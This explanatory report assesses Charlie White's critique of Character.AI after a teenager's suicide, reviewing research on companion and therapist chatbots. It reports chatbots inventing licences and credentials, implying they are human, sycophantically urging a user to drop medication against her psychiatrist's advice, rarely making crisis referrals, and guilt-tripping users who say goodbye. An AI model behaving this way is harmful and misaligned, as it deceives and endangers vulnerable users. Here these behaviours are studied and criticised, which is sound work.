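# Charlie White's argument about AI companion chatbots, loneliness and vulnerable young users

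## What White said and the death he was responding to

Charles White Jr., also known as MoistCr1TiKaL, is an American YouTuber who runs the channel penguinz0, where he is best known for deadpan commentary on internet culture and video games. The channel had 18.2 million subscribers in July 2026. After a 14-year-old boy's suicide became national news in October 2024, White made two videos about Character.AI, the app the boy had been using. He complained that its chatbots persistently pose as human professionals or real partners, and he called it dangerous and irresponsible to offer them.

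Character.AI was then the market leader in companion chatbots, which are chatbots designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

### Characters and the people who write them

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Both had left Google, which had reportedly quashed their attempts to develop a chatbot, according to Tubefilter's *Chatbot company Character.AI faces lawsuit over 14-year-old's death*. Google hired them back in August 2024 and took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), which first reported the boy's death to a wide public, quotes a 2023 podcast in which Shazeer predicted that the technology would be "super, super helpful" to people who are lonely or depressed.

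Users of the site talk to a "character", a persona usually written by another user and voiced by the company's language model. Lee and Joseph (2025) explain how people build one in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. The creator has four main fields to fill in. A short description appears beside the character's name in listings. The greeting opens the conversation and prompts both the user and the model. A long description, of up to 500 letters and spaces, covers the persona's history and mannerisms, and a definition of up to 32,000 can hold anything else the creator wants. In Lee and Joseph's sample, 33% of characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition.

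For most characters, then, the author writes little more than a name, a tagline and an opening message, and the model generates the rest during the conversation. This is relevant to White's complaint because, if a character called "Doctor" claims a medical degree, the author may not have written that claim. The model may have generated it because a doctor would have a medical degree.

The site had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, and over half of them were 24 or younger. The company told Roose that the average user spent more than an hour a day there. Its terms set a minimum age of 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe, but the site had no controls at the time for parents to limit or monitor a child's use. The company barred minors from open-ended chat (free conversation with a character) in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In its announcement,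 *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it expected to complete a court-supervised sale by early December and would close the platform if it received no workable bid.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III was a ninth grader in Orlando. He started using Character.AI in April 2023, according to his mother's legal complaint, which ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* summarises. He grew most attached to a character he called Dany, modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Another user had written the character without HBO's permission. Roose, drawing on interviews with Setzer's mother, court filings, Setzer's journal and the chat logs, reports that he sent Dany updates on his life dozens of times a day. Some of the chats were romantic or sexual, and in others Dany served as a friend who never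 judged him and always texted back.

His parents and friends knew nothing of this. They saw him withdraw and lose interest in Formula 1 and in playing *Fortnite* with his friends. His grades slipped, and he got into trouble at school. He had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, but his mother said he had no serious behavioural or mental health problems before then. His parents arranged a therapist. He went five times and was diagnosed with anxiety and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, but he preferred to talk to Dany about his problems.

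At one point he told the character that he sometimes thought about suicide, and it replied in Daenerys's voice that he shouldn't talk like that. The app displayed no hotline number because the company had not yet introduced its crisis pop-up. On 28 February 2024 he wrote to the character that he loved it and would soon come home to it, and it asked him to do so "as soon as possible, my love". He died that night. Tubefilter attributes the difference between the two replies to subtext, saying that the model objected to his plain statement but took his talk of coming home at face value.

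Roose reports that Character.AI lets users rewrite a bot's messages, and that the company said someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the more sexual ones. Most of the messages he received were unedited. Roose states plainly that Setzer knew Dany was not a real person, and notes that a message above every chat reminded users that everything characters say is "made up". He also cautions that adolescent mental health problems rarely have a single cause.

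Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The claims, as listed in The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat*, were wrongful death, negligence, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which makes a manufacturer legally responsible for a defective design or a missing warning. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, it was the first suit of its kind, and other families later brought their own.

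### The first video and the "Psychologist" character

The main written source for White's two videos is Margarida Bastos's article for the entertainment site We Got This Covered, *Did a 'Game of Thrones' AI chatbot cause the death of a...*. Bastos writes that in the first video White warned about the dangers of AI built for companionship, using his conversation with a Character.AI character called "Psychologist" as an example. She found the conversation "worrisome" and thought it showed how badly the company's AI can blur real life and fiction. The article doesn't give the video's title or date, and it quotes none of the conversation, so readers can't tell what White typed, how the character replied, or whether it ever claimed outright to be human. The closest description is White's general remark in the second video that such bots do their utmost to seem human.

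Ragni (2024) reports in *Teens are reaching out to AI therapy bots at Character.ai* that Sam Zaia, a psychology student in New Zealand, made the character for personal use. His friends were busy, human therapy was too expensive, and he wanted "someone or something" to talk to, according to a BBC report excerpted in *Could a chatbot be your therapist?* He trained the character by talking to it and shaping its answers with principles from his degree. Other people began using it, and by January 2024, about a year after he made it, it had handled 78 million messages, 18 million of them since the previous November. For comparison, the median character in Lee and Joseph's sample had 373 interactions.

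Ragni counts 475 characters on the site offering this sort of support, including a "Therapist" with 12 million messages. Character.AI responded at the time that its users mostly came for role-play, and the top of its rankings supports this, where Raiden Shogun, a video game character, had 282 million messages. "Psychologist" still kept growing, and had passed 95 million messages by May 2024, according to the University of Cincinnati's *The Verge: The teens making friends with AI chatbots* (2024), a summary of a magazine article.

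That article suggests what White may have encountered. The Verge's reporters opened accounts and described invented teenage problems to the character. It responded with mental health diagnoses and potentially damaging inferences about the user, and it often tried to start cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought. Theresa Plewman, a psychotherapist consulted by the BBC, also objected to the character's hasty assumptions, though she thought an instant reply could help someone in crisis. Both reports suggest that the program imitates a clinician confidently but badly. Neither describes it insisting that it is a person, which is the part of White's charge that most needed a transcript to support it.

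A user who opened "Psychologist" therefore got two conflicting messages. Ragni notes that the greeting always began with the company's warning that the answers were made up, but the character's name and manner suggested otherwise throughout the conversation.

White's choice of this character is relevant to Setzer's case because Setzer, though attached to a fantasy queen, had also talked to a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Arthur Evans Jr., chief executive of the American Psychological Association, pointed to this in 2025 when citing the lawsuits against the company, according to a *New York Times* excerpt in the AI Incident Database.

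### The second video and the argument in it

White called the second video "I Didn't Think This Would be Controversial". That title and his dare to viewers to "toss tomatoes" at him imply that the first video had met with disagreement. Bastos writes that White doubled down but does not report what viewers had objected to, and the passage quoted from the video restates White's position without addressing any particular criticism.

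Character.AI's users were angry that week. Know Your Meme's *Character.AI Teen Suicide Lawsuit* documents that on 22 October, the day before the *Times* column appeared, users noticed that searches for Targaryen characters returned nothing. The newsletter The Deep View quotes a Reddit user who had relied on the app to cope after a traumatic event and had now lost the stories written there. The user also said that the community had been begging the company for months to restrict the app to adults. None of these people was responding to White, so their complaints show only the general mood at the time.

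The short quoted passage contains a fairly complete argument. White states the first four claims below, and his wording implies the last two.

1. The bots try to convince users that they are human. White states this, and strongly: such an AI "tries its absolute best" to do it.
2. They present what they offer as "legitimate professional help or a legitimate emotional connection and relationship". He states this too.
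3. Users then lose the ability to tell what is real, and for that reason become attached. He states both steps, and predicts that more such cases will "inevitably" follow.
4. It is dangerous and irresponsible to have AI that behaves this way. He states the judgement. That it falls on the company, and not on a hobbyist like Zaia, is a natural reading, but the quoted words do not name anyone.
5. People who believe they are already getting professional help will not look for it elsewhere. This is only implied, by his stress on the word "legitimate".
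6. Setzer's death was a case of this kind. This is implied as well: to speak of "more scenarios" is to assume there has already been one.

Claims 3 and 6 are hard to reconcile. In claim 3, confusion leads to attachment. But by Roose's account, Setzer was not confused about what Dany was and became deeply attached anyway. White could answer that knowing a fact is different from feeling that it is true late at night in the middle of a conversation. One line in Setzer's journal lends this some support. He wrote that he liked staying in his room because he began to "detach from this 'reality'" and felt closer to Dany. But the claim would then be that a simulated relationship can absorb someone who knows it is simulated, which is weaker than the claim White made.

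A clearer label ought to help if users become attached because they have been fooled, but it probably won't do much if they already know they are talking to an AI. Character.AI's first response included a clearer label, although the old notice had already told Setzer that the replies were made up. By December 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported, a line under the dialogue box told users "This is an AI and not a real person" and advised them to treat everything it said as fiction.

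In claim 1, fighting "tooth and nail" is White's figure of speech. In literal terms, the claim would be that when a user doubts whether a character is human, the replies keep asserting that it is. Anyone with an account could test that, and in January 2026 two consumer groups published trials of five therapist characters in the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). Claim 5 is less obvious than it sounds. Many of Zaia's correspondents told him that they opened "Psychologist" at two in the morning, when they could not reach a friend or a therapist, but that does not show whether they looked for a therapist the next day.

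In his quoted words, White refers to "users" and "people", never to children, so his view on whether minors should have access is unknown, even though a minor's death prompted both videos. He makes a moral judgement with the word "irresponsible" but gives no opinion on whether the company should be legally liable. He also does not mention loneliness. Bastos introduces that theme, opening the article with a "loneliness epidemic" and citing the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the sociologist Sherry Turkle on it. White may have covered any of these points elsewhere in the two videos.

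There is no sign that he came back to the subject. Accounts of his activities in 2025 and 2026 mention a mock retirement, a new gaming channel, a tribute to his late friend and chess teacher Daniel Naroditsky and a planned film of his comic series, but nothing further on companion chatbots. He may still have discussed them, since he comments on internet news for a living and such summaries would leave out a passing remark in a video or livestream.

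## Whether chatbots pose as human professionals and steer users from help

White based his case on one conversation with "Psychologist", and he did not distinguish between three things a chatbot might do: claim to be human, claim to be a qualified professional, and keep people away from real help. Researchers, reporters and state officials have since looked for each of these on Character.AI and its competitors. They have repeatedly found bots inventing professional licences. The evidence that bots discourage users from getting help is newer and comes mostly from tests with invented users. Hardly anyone has measured how often bots claim to be human.

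### Claiming to be human

The clearest example comes from Nomi, another companion app. In *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens*, Parvez reports on a November 2025 Food and Drug Administration meeting on AI therapy and cites a Nomi bot that told a user it was "a real human being" with a licence to practise psychology. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) write that Character.AI characters "may say they are human when asked", but don't report how often this happens. In their transcripts, the characters mostly imply that they are human. One therapist character, for example, told the tester that it had "been there too" with a medication that didn't suit it.

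Such answers follow from how the software works. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. On Character.AI, the text it continues starts with the character's profile, so when a user asks "Psychologist" where it trained, the model names a university, as a psychologist would. This requires no intention to deceive, and the model may well produce the correct answer when it isn't playing a character.

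Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, measured this effect in sixteen models whose weights are public. Each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, it also ran with no role and as an ordinary AI assistant. Diep asked four questions about the source and limits of the model's knowledge, repeated the conversation 50 times for each model and role, and had another AI model check whether each of the 19,200 answers acknowledged being an AI. More than 99% of answers did so without a professional role, compared with 36% with one. The rate was lowest for the neurosurgeon, at 24%. On the opening question, about how it had acquired its knowledge, under 4% of the neurosurgeon's answers mentioned AI, and some described medical school and surgical residencies.

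Diep then added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, which raised the disclosure rate from 23% to 67%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered it to 12%. The roleplay result is awkward for Character.AI, which defends its characters as roleplay, because the framing that is supposed to make things clear to the user made the model less likely to break character.

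The experiment didn't include Character.AI's own model or a therapist role, and Diep never asked the models directly whether they were human. Failing to mention being an AI also falls short of claiming to be a person. So the results support White's complaint that role-playing bots pass as people by default, but they don't show a bot that "tries its absolute best" to convince anyone it's human. They also suggest that a company could reduce the problem considerably with one sentence of instructions, although the effect varied a lot between models and a few didn't improve.

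### Inventing a licence

Testers have found much more evidence on this question. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described weeks of conversations on AI Studio, the tool that lets users of Meta's apps make their own chatbots. When the reporter pressed for credentials, most of the therapy bots listed made-up licence numbers, degrees and private practices. One offered to guide the reporter through checking its number with the psychology licensing boards. The reporter had made some of the bots, and the rest were by strangers.

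Two months later, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups asked every state's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Meta and Character.AI. For their complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), testers talked to the most popular therapy bot on each platform. Meta's bot claimed to be licensed in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. Character.AI's bot, which had 46 million interactions, claimed two counselling credentials. When testers asked for a licence number, it replied that its code of ethics forbade sharing one.

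The testers also built a "Trauma therapist" character and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The chatbot still claimed to have a North Carolina licence and gave a number that matched nobody on the state's register. This is the best evidence that a false credential can come from the model rather than from the hobbyist who writes a character. But the tester had opened the conversation by saying they were glad to see that the therapist was licensed. Models tend to agree with and affirm what users say, which researchers call sycophancy, and this may explain the false claim just as well as the therapist role does.

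Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a similar exchange. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie brought up depression and offered an assessment. It said it had trained at Imperial College London, and when he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number. In June, Jaxon White's article for the news site Spotlight PA, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (2026), reported that chatbots on five websites had made the same claim when prompted.

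This evidence doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The testers sought out therapist bots and usually asked about credentials. In the one small set where the total is known, Hengesbach and Winters found that one of five characters falsely claimed a licence. But a user who wonders whether a bot is qualified would ask the same question, and would get a false answer on several services more than a year after the first reports. The behaviour is avoidable, since ChatGPT claimed neither a psychiatric licence nor confidentiality when the Consumer Federation of America asked it similar questions.

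### Discouraging real help

In January 2026, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America published a test by Hengesbach and Winters of how therapist characters behave over a long conversation. One researcher chose Character.AI's four most used general therapist characters and its most used psychiatrist character, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked a new antidepressant and distrusted the psychiatrist who had prescribed it.

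STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025) recounts the most alarming of these conversations, which Hengesbach had with a character called "Therapist". When she first suggested stopping the medication, the bot asked whether she had spoken to her doctor. Fifteen messages later, it called the idea brave. She then asked outright whether it was a good idea, and the bot warned her about withdrawal and recommended a doctor's guidance. About thirty messages after that, it gave her its own plan for coming off the drug. When she told it her psychiatrist thought the medication was good for her, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment", and soon advised her to trust her instincts.

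The psychiatrist character resisted for longer but eventually gave her a plan too. All five characters flattered the user and sided with her complaints to some degree, but some also encouraged her to seek care. One suggested she discuss her feelings with her psychiatrist instead of stopping abruptly, and even the bot that later dismissed professional advice had suggested finding a new doctor who would listen.

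Sycophancy and the length of the conversation probably combine here. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because developers tune models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy. A long conversation compounds the problem because every reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. After sixty messages of grievance against a psychiatrist, another grievance is the natural next line. Hengesbach and Winters quote OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", and an Anthropic researcher's explanation that what seems natural to a model gets "swayed by what's already been said".

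However, their own test can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of the tester's pressure, because she became more determined to stop the medication as the conversation went on and wanted to see how far the bot would go. With only one conversation per character, it's also unclear how often this would happen again. Hengesbach acknowledges that her experience may not be typical.

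Liao, Lim and colleagues, who work mostly at Singapore's media and technology regulator, published a much larger evaluation, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, in October 2026. They ran 960 conversations of twenty turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots, through the interfaces the public uses. An AI model played six invented users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each user appeared at two stages of crisis, having suicidal thoughts and planning suicide. A second AI model checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones.

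One harmful behaviour, "substituting professional care", is close to what White was worried about. A reply is marked for this only if it explicitly claims to replace professional care or actively discourages the user from seeking help, not if it merely fails to suggest a doctor. The table gives the average number of marks for this behaviour per conversation and the share of conversations with at least five harmful marks of any kind.

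| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful marks | Substituting care, suicidal thoughts | Substituting care, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 2.18 | 5.47 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 2.42 | 6.73 |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 2.40 | 5.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 1.48 | 5.02 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 1.07 | 5.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
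| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The companion apps also rarely made crisis referrals, doing so in 5.4% of the conversations about suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of those about planning, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general-purpose chatbots.

These figures support White's worry that chatbots keep users from help, but they undercut his explanation that posing as a professional is the cause. If it were, the "Therapist" character should stand out in the last two columns, and it doesn't. A cheerleader character who bullies the user discouraged or replaced professional care at least as often. Grok, which isn't a companion app and had no assigned character, did so almost as often. Bots give this bad advice without the therapist role, though the role may make it more believable, which this evaluation didn't measure.

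The exact numbers are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but not the AI judge's marks. Only four of them agreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", which the team then revised. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it might favour OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic's Claude did even better on the overall measure. Real people in crisis may also write differently from simulated ones. Even so, judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap between five marks per conversation and fewer than one.

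Character.AI may have improved since Liao and colleagues collected their data between May and July 2026. Kentucky's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the company's chatbots encouraged self-harm in conversations from 2025. In October, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce this behavior for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* and couldn't. The company had added safety measures since those conversations. However, this was only one reporter's attempt, and the failures in the longer tests often took many messages to appear.

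### The psychologists' warning and the fiction defence

The American Psychological Association had raised concerns before most of these tests existed. The New York Times' *Human Therapists Prepare for Battle Against A.I. Pretenders* (2025) reports that Evans, the association's chief executive, warned a Federal Trade Commission panel about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists while reinforcing whatever a user already thinks. He feared they could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, and said a human therapist who gave such answers could lose their licence. He also argued that people would get a mistaken idea of "what good psychological care is", a harm that could affect users who are never in danger.

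Evans was relying on two lawsuits, and his association represents a profession that competes with these bots. But later tests have largely supported his main technical point, that the bots fail to challenge dangerous beliefs. This failure also matters more than posing as a professional, because a bot that openly called itself software would still be dangerous if it told a patient to ignore her psychiatrist.

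In Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), a Character.AI spokesperson defends the company by calling its characters "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and pointing to "prominent disclaimers in every chat". The company strengthened these disclaimers in October 2024, according to the Consumer Federation of America. By mid-2025, the most popular therapist character opened with a notice that began "This is not a real person or licensed professional" and said that nothing in the chat could replace professional advice or treatment. That notice disappears once the conversation is under way, but the line under the text box stays. By January 2026, that line included "What is said should not be relied upon as fact or advice."

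The disclaimer is clear, and a user would have to ignore it for two hours to be in the position Hengesbach was pretending to be in. But other content on the site contradicts it. Hengesbach and Winters found one character described as "a licensed therapist" and another that offered diagnoses, although the company's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. And when a user asks whether a character is licensed, the bot may answer "yes" a few centimetres above the disclaimer.

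There is little evidence on whether people heed such labels. Hengesbach found it easy to remember that the therapist was fictional, but she notes that she had made up her symptoms too. According to Diep's summary of the most relevant experiment (Metzger and colleagues, 2024), people trusted a chatbot more when it had an authoritative style, and telling them beforehand that it might be inaccurate didn't reduce their trust. A notice that there is no person on the other end might work better than that warning about accuracy.

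Hengesbach and Winters cite a study whose participants said general-purpose chatbots had improved their relationships and helped them heal from trauma and loss. In another study, people who used a purpose-built therapy bot reported less anxiety and depression, but that bot, unlike "Therapist" or "Emilie", was trained on current clinical practice.

Amal, a 20-year-old who spoke to Parvez, began using AI at 17 to unload her worries at night. She feels calmer afterwards, and she would choose a chatbot over a therapist because it's free. Nobody had tricked her into thinking it was a professional. Her case fits White's fear that a chatbot can replace proper care, but her reason is price. Someone who can't afford a therapist may realistically get no help at all without a chatbot. The tests with invented patients can't show how common either situation is, because those patients don't have to decide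 whether to book an appointment.

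## Whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness or create dependence

Researchers have mostly asked whether chatbots make people more or less lonely, and whether some users develop emotional dependence, meaning that they rely on a chatbot for comfort, find it hard to cut down, and lose sleep, study time or relationships because of it. Few have set out to test White's claim that users become attached because they can no longer tell what is real. But several studies also recorded what users believed about the chatbot, which makes it possible to check White's explanation as well as his worry.

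### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In an April 2023 experiment, adults spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. Scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the AI, and by about the same amount among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each because about half of the participants failed a comprehension check and were excluded, but the results held when the researchers included most of those people.

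A year later, the team asked people to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week, while a comparison group only reported how lonely they felt. The 314 people who finished the chatbot week were on average 6 points less lonely after a session than before it. Their scores after a session were also significantly lower than those of the 362 comparison participants on four of the seven days. The effect is modest and doesn't seem to build up. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users, so each session probably gave only temporary relief.

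Another of their experiments suggests that the relief comes partly from feeling heard. The researchers gave one language model three sets of instructions and tested the resulting chatbots on 1,381 people. A warm companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a bot that handled only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no effect. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the assistant. Feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed.

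*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots make everyone who tries them dependent, although people who chat daily because a researcher asks them to may differ from those who seek out a companion.

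### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for both harm and benefit in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some participants chose their own topics. Others got a daily personal prompt meant to resemble companion use, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The rest got a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology.

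People with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded with longer daily use. Across all conditions, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain either change.

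The result closest to White's worry is that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. They chose for themselves how much to use it, so the result is hard to interpret.

Suppose that 50 lonely people score 3 on a four-point loneliness scale, 50 other people score 2, and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If 40 of the lonely people become heavy users, because they have more empty evenings, and only 10 of the others do, the heavy users will average 2.8 and the light users 2.2. Heavy use would appear to make people lonelier, when loneliness actually led to heavy use. If a researcher instead assigns people to heavy or light use by tossing a coin, each group will contain about 25 lonely people and 25 others, and both will start with an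 average of about 2.5. Any later gap larger than chance would produce must then come from the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the simplest version of this problem. This adjustment can't account for events during the month. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone lonelier and also leave them with more time for ChatGPT.

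The same difficulty affects the most relevant survey, which covers Character.AI users. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as friend, companion or romantic partner. Overall, people who used the site more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used the site intensively or confided a great deal in its chatbots.

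People with few friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, so their low well-being may have preceded the chatbot use. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that using chatbots for companionship weakened the usual link between a small social circle and low well-being. If chatbots could replace missing friends, one would expect this use to weaken the link at least a little.

### What teenagers write about it

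All of these participants were adults. Much of the detailed evidence about teenagers' attachment comes from their Reddit posts, which a group at Drexel University has analysed in two papers. One of these, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), compares 318 posts on the Character.AI forum by users who presented themselves as 13 to 17 with the standard signs of behavioural addiction. The most common theme was frustration with their own use, in 19% of posts. In 13.5% the writer felt attached to a bot, in 12.6% they put Character.AI ahead of everything else, and in 4.7% they had quit and gone back. Many had started using it to cope with distress or because they were lonely.

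The second analysis came out in September 2026 and is much larger. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. The posts were about Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and other services. They sorted quotations from the posts into 53 topics and seven broad themes. The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, was the harms of dependence, including guilt, stigma, long hours on screen and trouble at school. Another theme, with 1,553 posts, was the chatbot as an always-available source of comfort. A single post could describe both.

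Both analyses searched for people who were likely to have a problem. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) instead used general forums, comparing 1,489 posts from communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents. Teenagers and parents mentioned attachment or dependence as a risk about equally often, in 19% and 16% of posts. But parents raised sexual or age-inappropriate content in 47% of posts, compared with 6% for teenagers, and teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of posts, compared with 5% for parents. Berkane and colleagues think that parents report what they can see. A parent can notice that a child is up all night or spot an explicit message in a chat log, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks unremarkable.

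These posts can't show how common dependence is. A teenager who chats for twenty minutes and then stops has little reason to write about it, and the first Drexel search used words such as "addict" and "obsess", so its percentages apply only to people who were already worried. Parents often post after a discovery or a crisis. Nobody verified the teenagers' ages or followed them over time, so the posts also can't establish that a chatbot caused the problems. They are much better evidence of what attachment is like for the people who experience it.

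### Whether attachment requires confusion

In their September 2026 analysis, Namvarpour and colleagues report that knowing the chatbot was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, and said in the same sentence that they knew it wasn't real. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Setzer, too, knew that Dany was not a person. White was right to worry about attachment, since it can evidently cause real suffering. But his explanation requires that users first lose the distinction between a chatbot and a person, and these users became attached without losing it.

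The 2023 loneliness experiment came close to testing this step directly. De Freitas and colleagues told some participants they would chat with a person, then connected them to a chatbot instructed to act human and reply at a human pace. Only 37% believed it. Among those 32 people, loneliness fell by 9.9 points, compared with 6.8 among people who knew their partner was artificial. Relative to how much scores varied within each group, the two effects were nearly the same size, and the people who were fooled had started out lonelier, which left them more room to improve. Believing the partner is human may help a little, but people got most of the relief without that belief. The experiment measured how people felt after 15 minutes and did not test whether they became attached. A current model would also probably fool more of them.

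The results from Fang and colleagues also pose a problem for White's argument. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, the expressive voice produced the least dependence and plain text produced the most. If users become dependent because a chatbot seems human, the expressive voice should have produced the most. Participants did choose to talk to the expressive voice for longer, though, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

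The same trial is consistent with a weaker version of White's idea. People who saw the chatbot as a friend, or thought it shared their emotions, were more dependent on it at the end. Someone can believe a program has feelings without believing that a human is typing the replies, so a notice saying "this is an AI" wouldn't correct that belief.

A few users do lose track of what is real. One writer in the larger Drexel analysis sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in real life or in a chat, and a parent quoted by Berkane and colleagues had tried to explain that a bot was only a bot but wasn't believed. The earlier Drexel analysis put 22 of its 318 posts under "chatbot as companion or real person", a category that doesn't separate users who mistook the bot for a person from those who were only devoted to it. Confusing chats with real events also sounds more like a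 result of long immersion than a cause of it. If so, White has the order backwards for these users, although nobody has followed them for long enough to confirm it.

### What holds users who know it is software

Namvarpour and colleagues attribute attachment to a feeling of give and take that doesn't depend on deception. The chatbot responds to what the user has just written, draws on earlier conversations, and has a stable name and manner, so the user feels that someone is there.

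Users mention constant availability more than any other feature. A friend may be asleep or tired of the subject, but a chatbot answers at once and the user doesn't have to give anything in return. One user wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. Another woke up to find the site down and had a panic attack.

A companion chatbot's memory makes it hard to replace. Users wrote biographies for their characters, reminded them of details they had forgotten and copied old conversations into new accounts. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. A company that controls the memory and the model therefore has a power over its most attached customers that an ordinary subscription service lacks.

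Agreement probably plays a part as well. The sycophancy that led therapist characters to side with users against their doctors also makes a companion easier to talk to than a parent. One parent in Berkane and colleagues' sample asked why a child would take a request to someone who might refuse when the companion never will. This is an observation rather than an experimental result, and it is hard to separate the effect of agreement from that of feeling heard.

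The evidence is firmer on what happens when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to be hurt, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back.

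| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its result suggests that the behaviour is avoidable. It's less clear that the other companies planned the behaviour. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", and a model playing a clingy character could produce the same line without any instruction to keep the user online.

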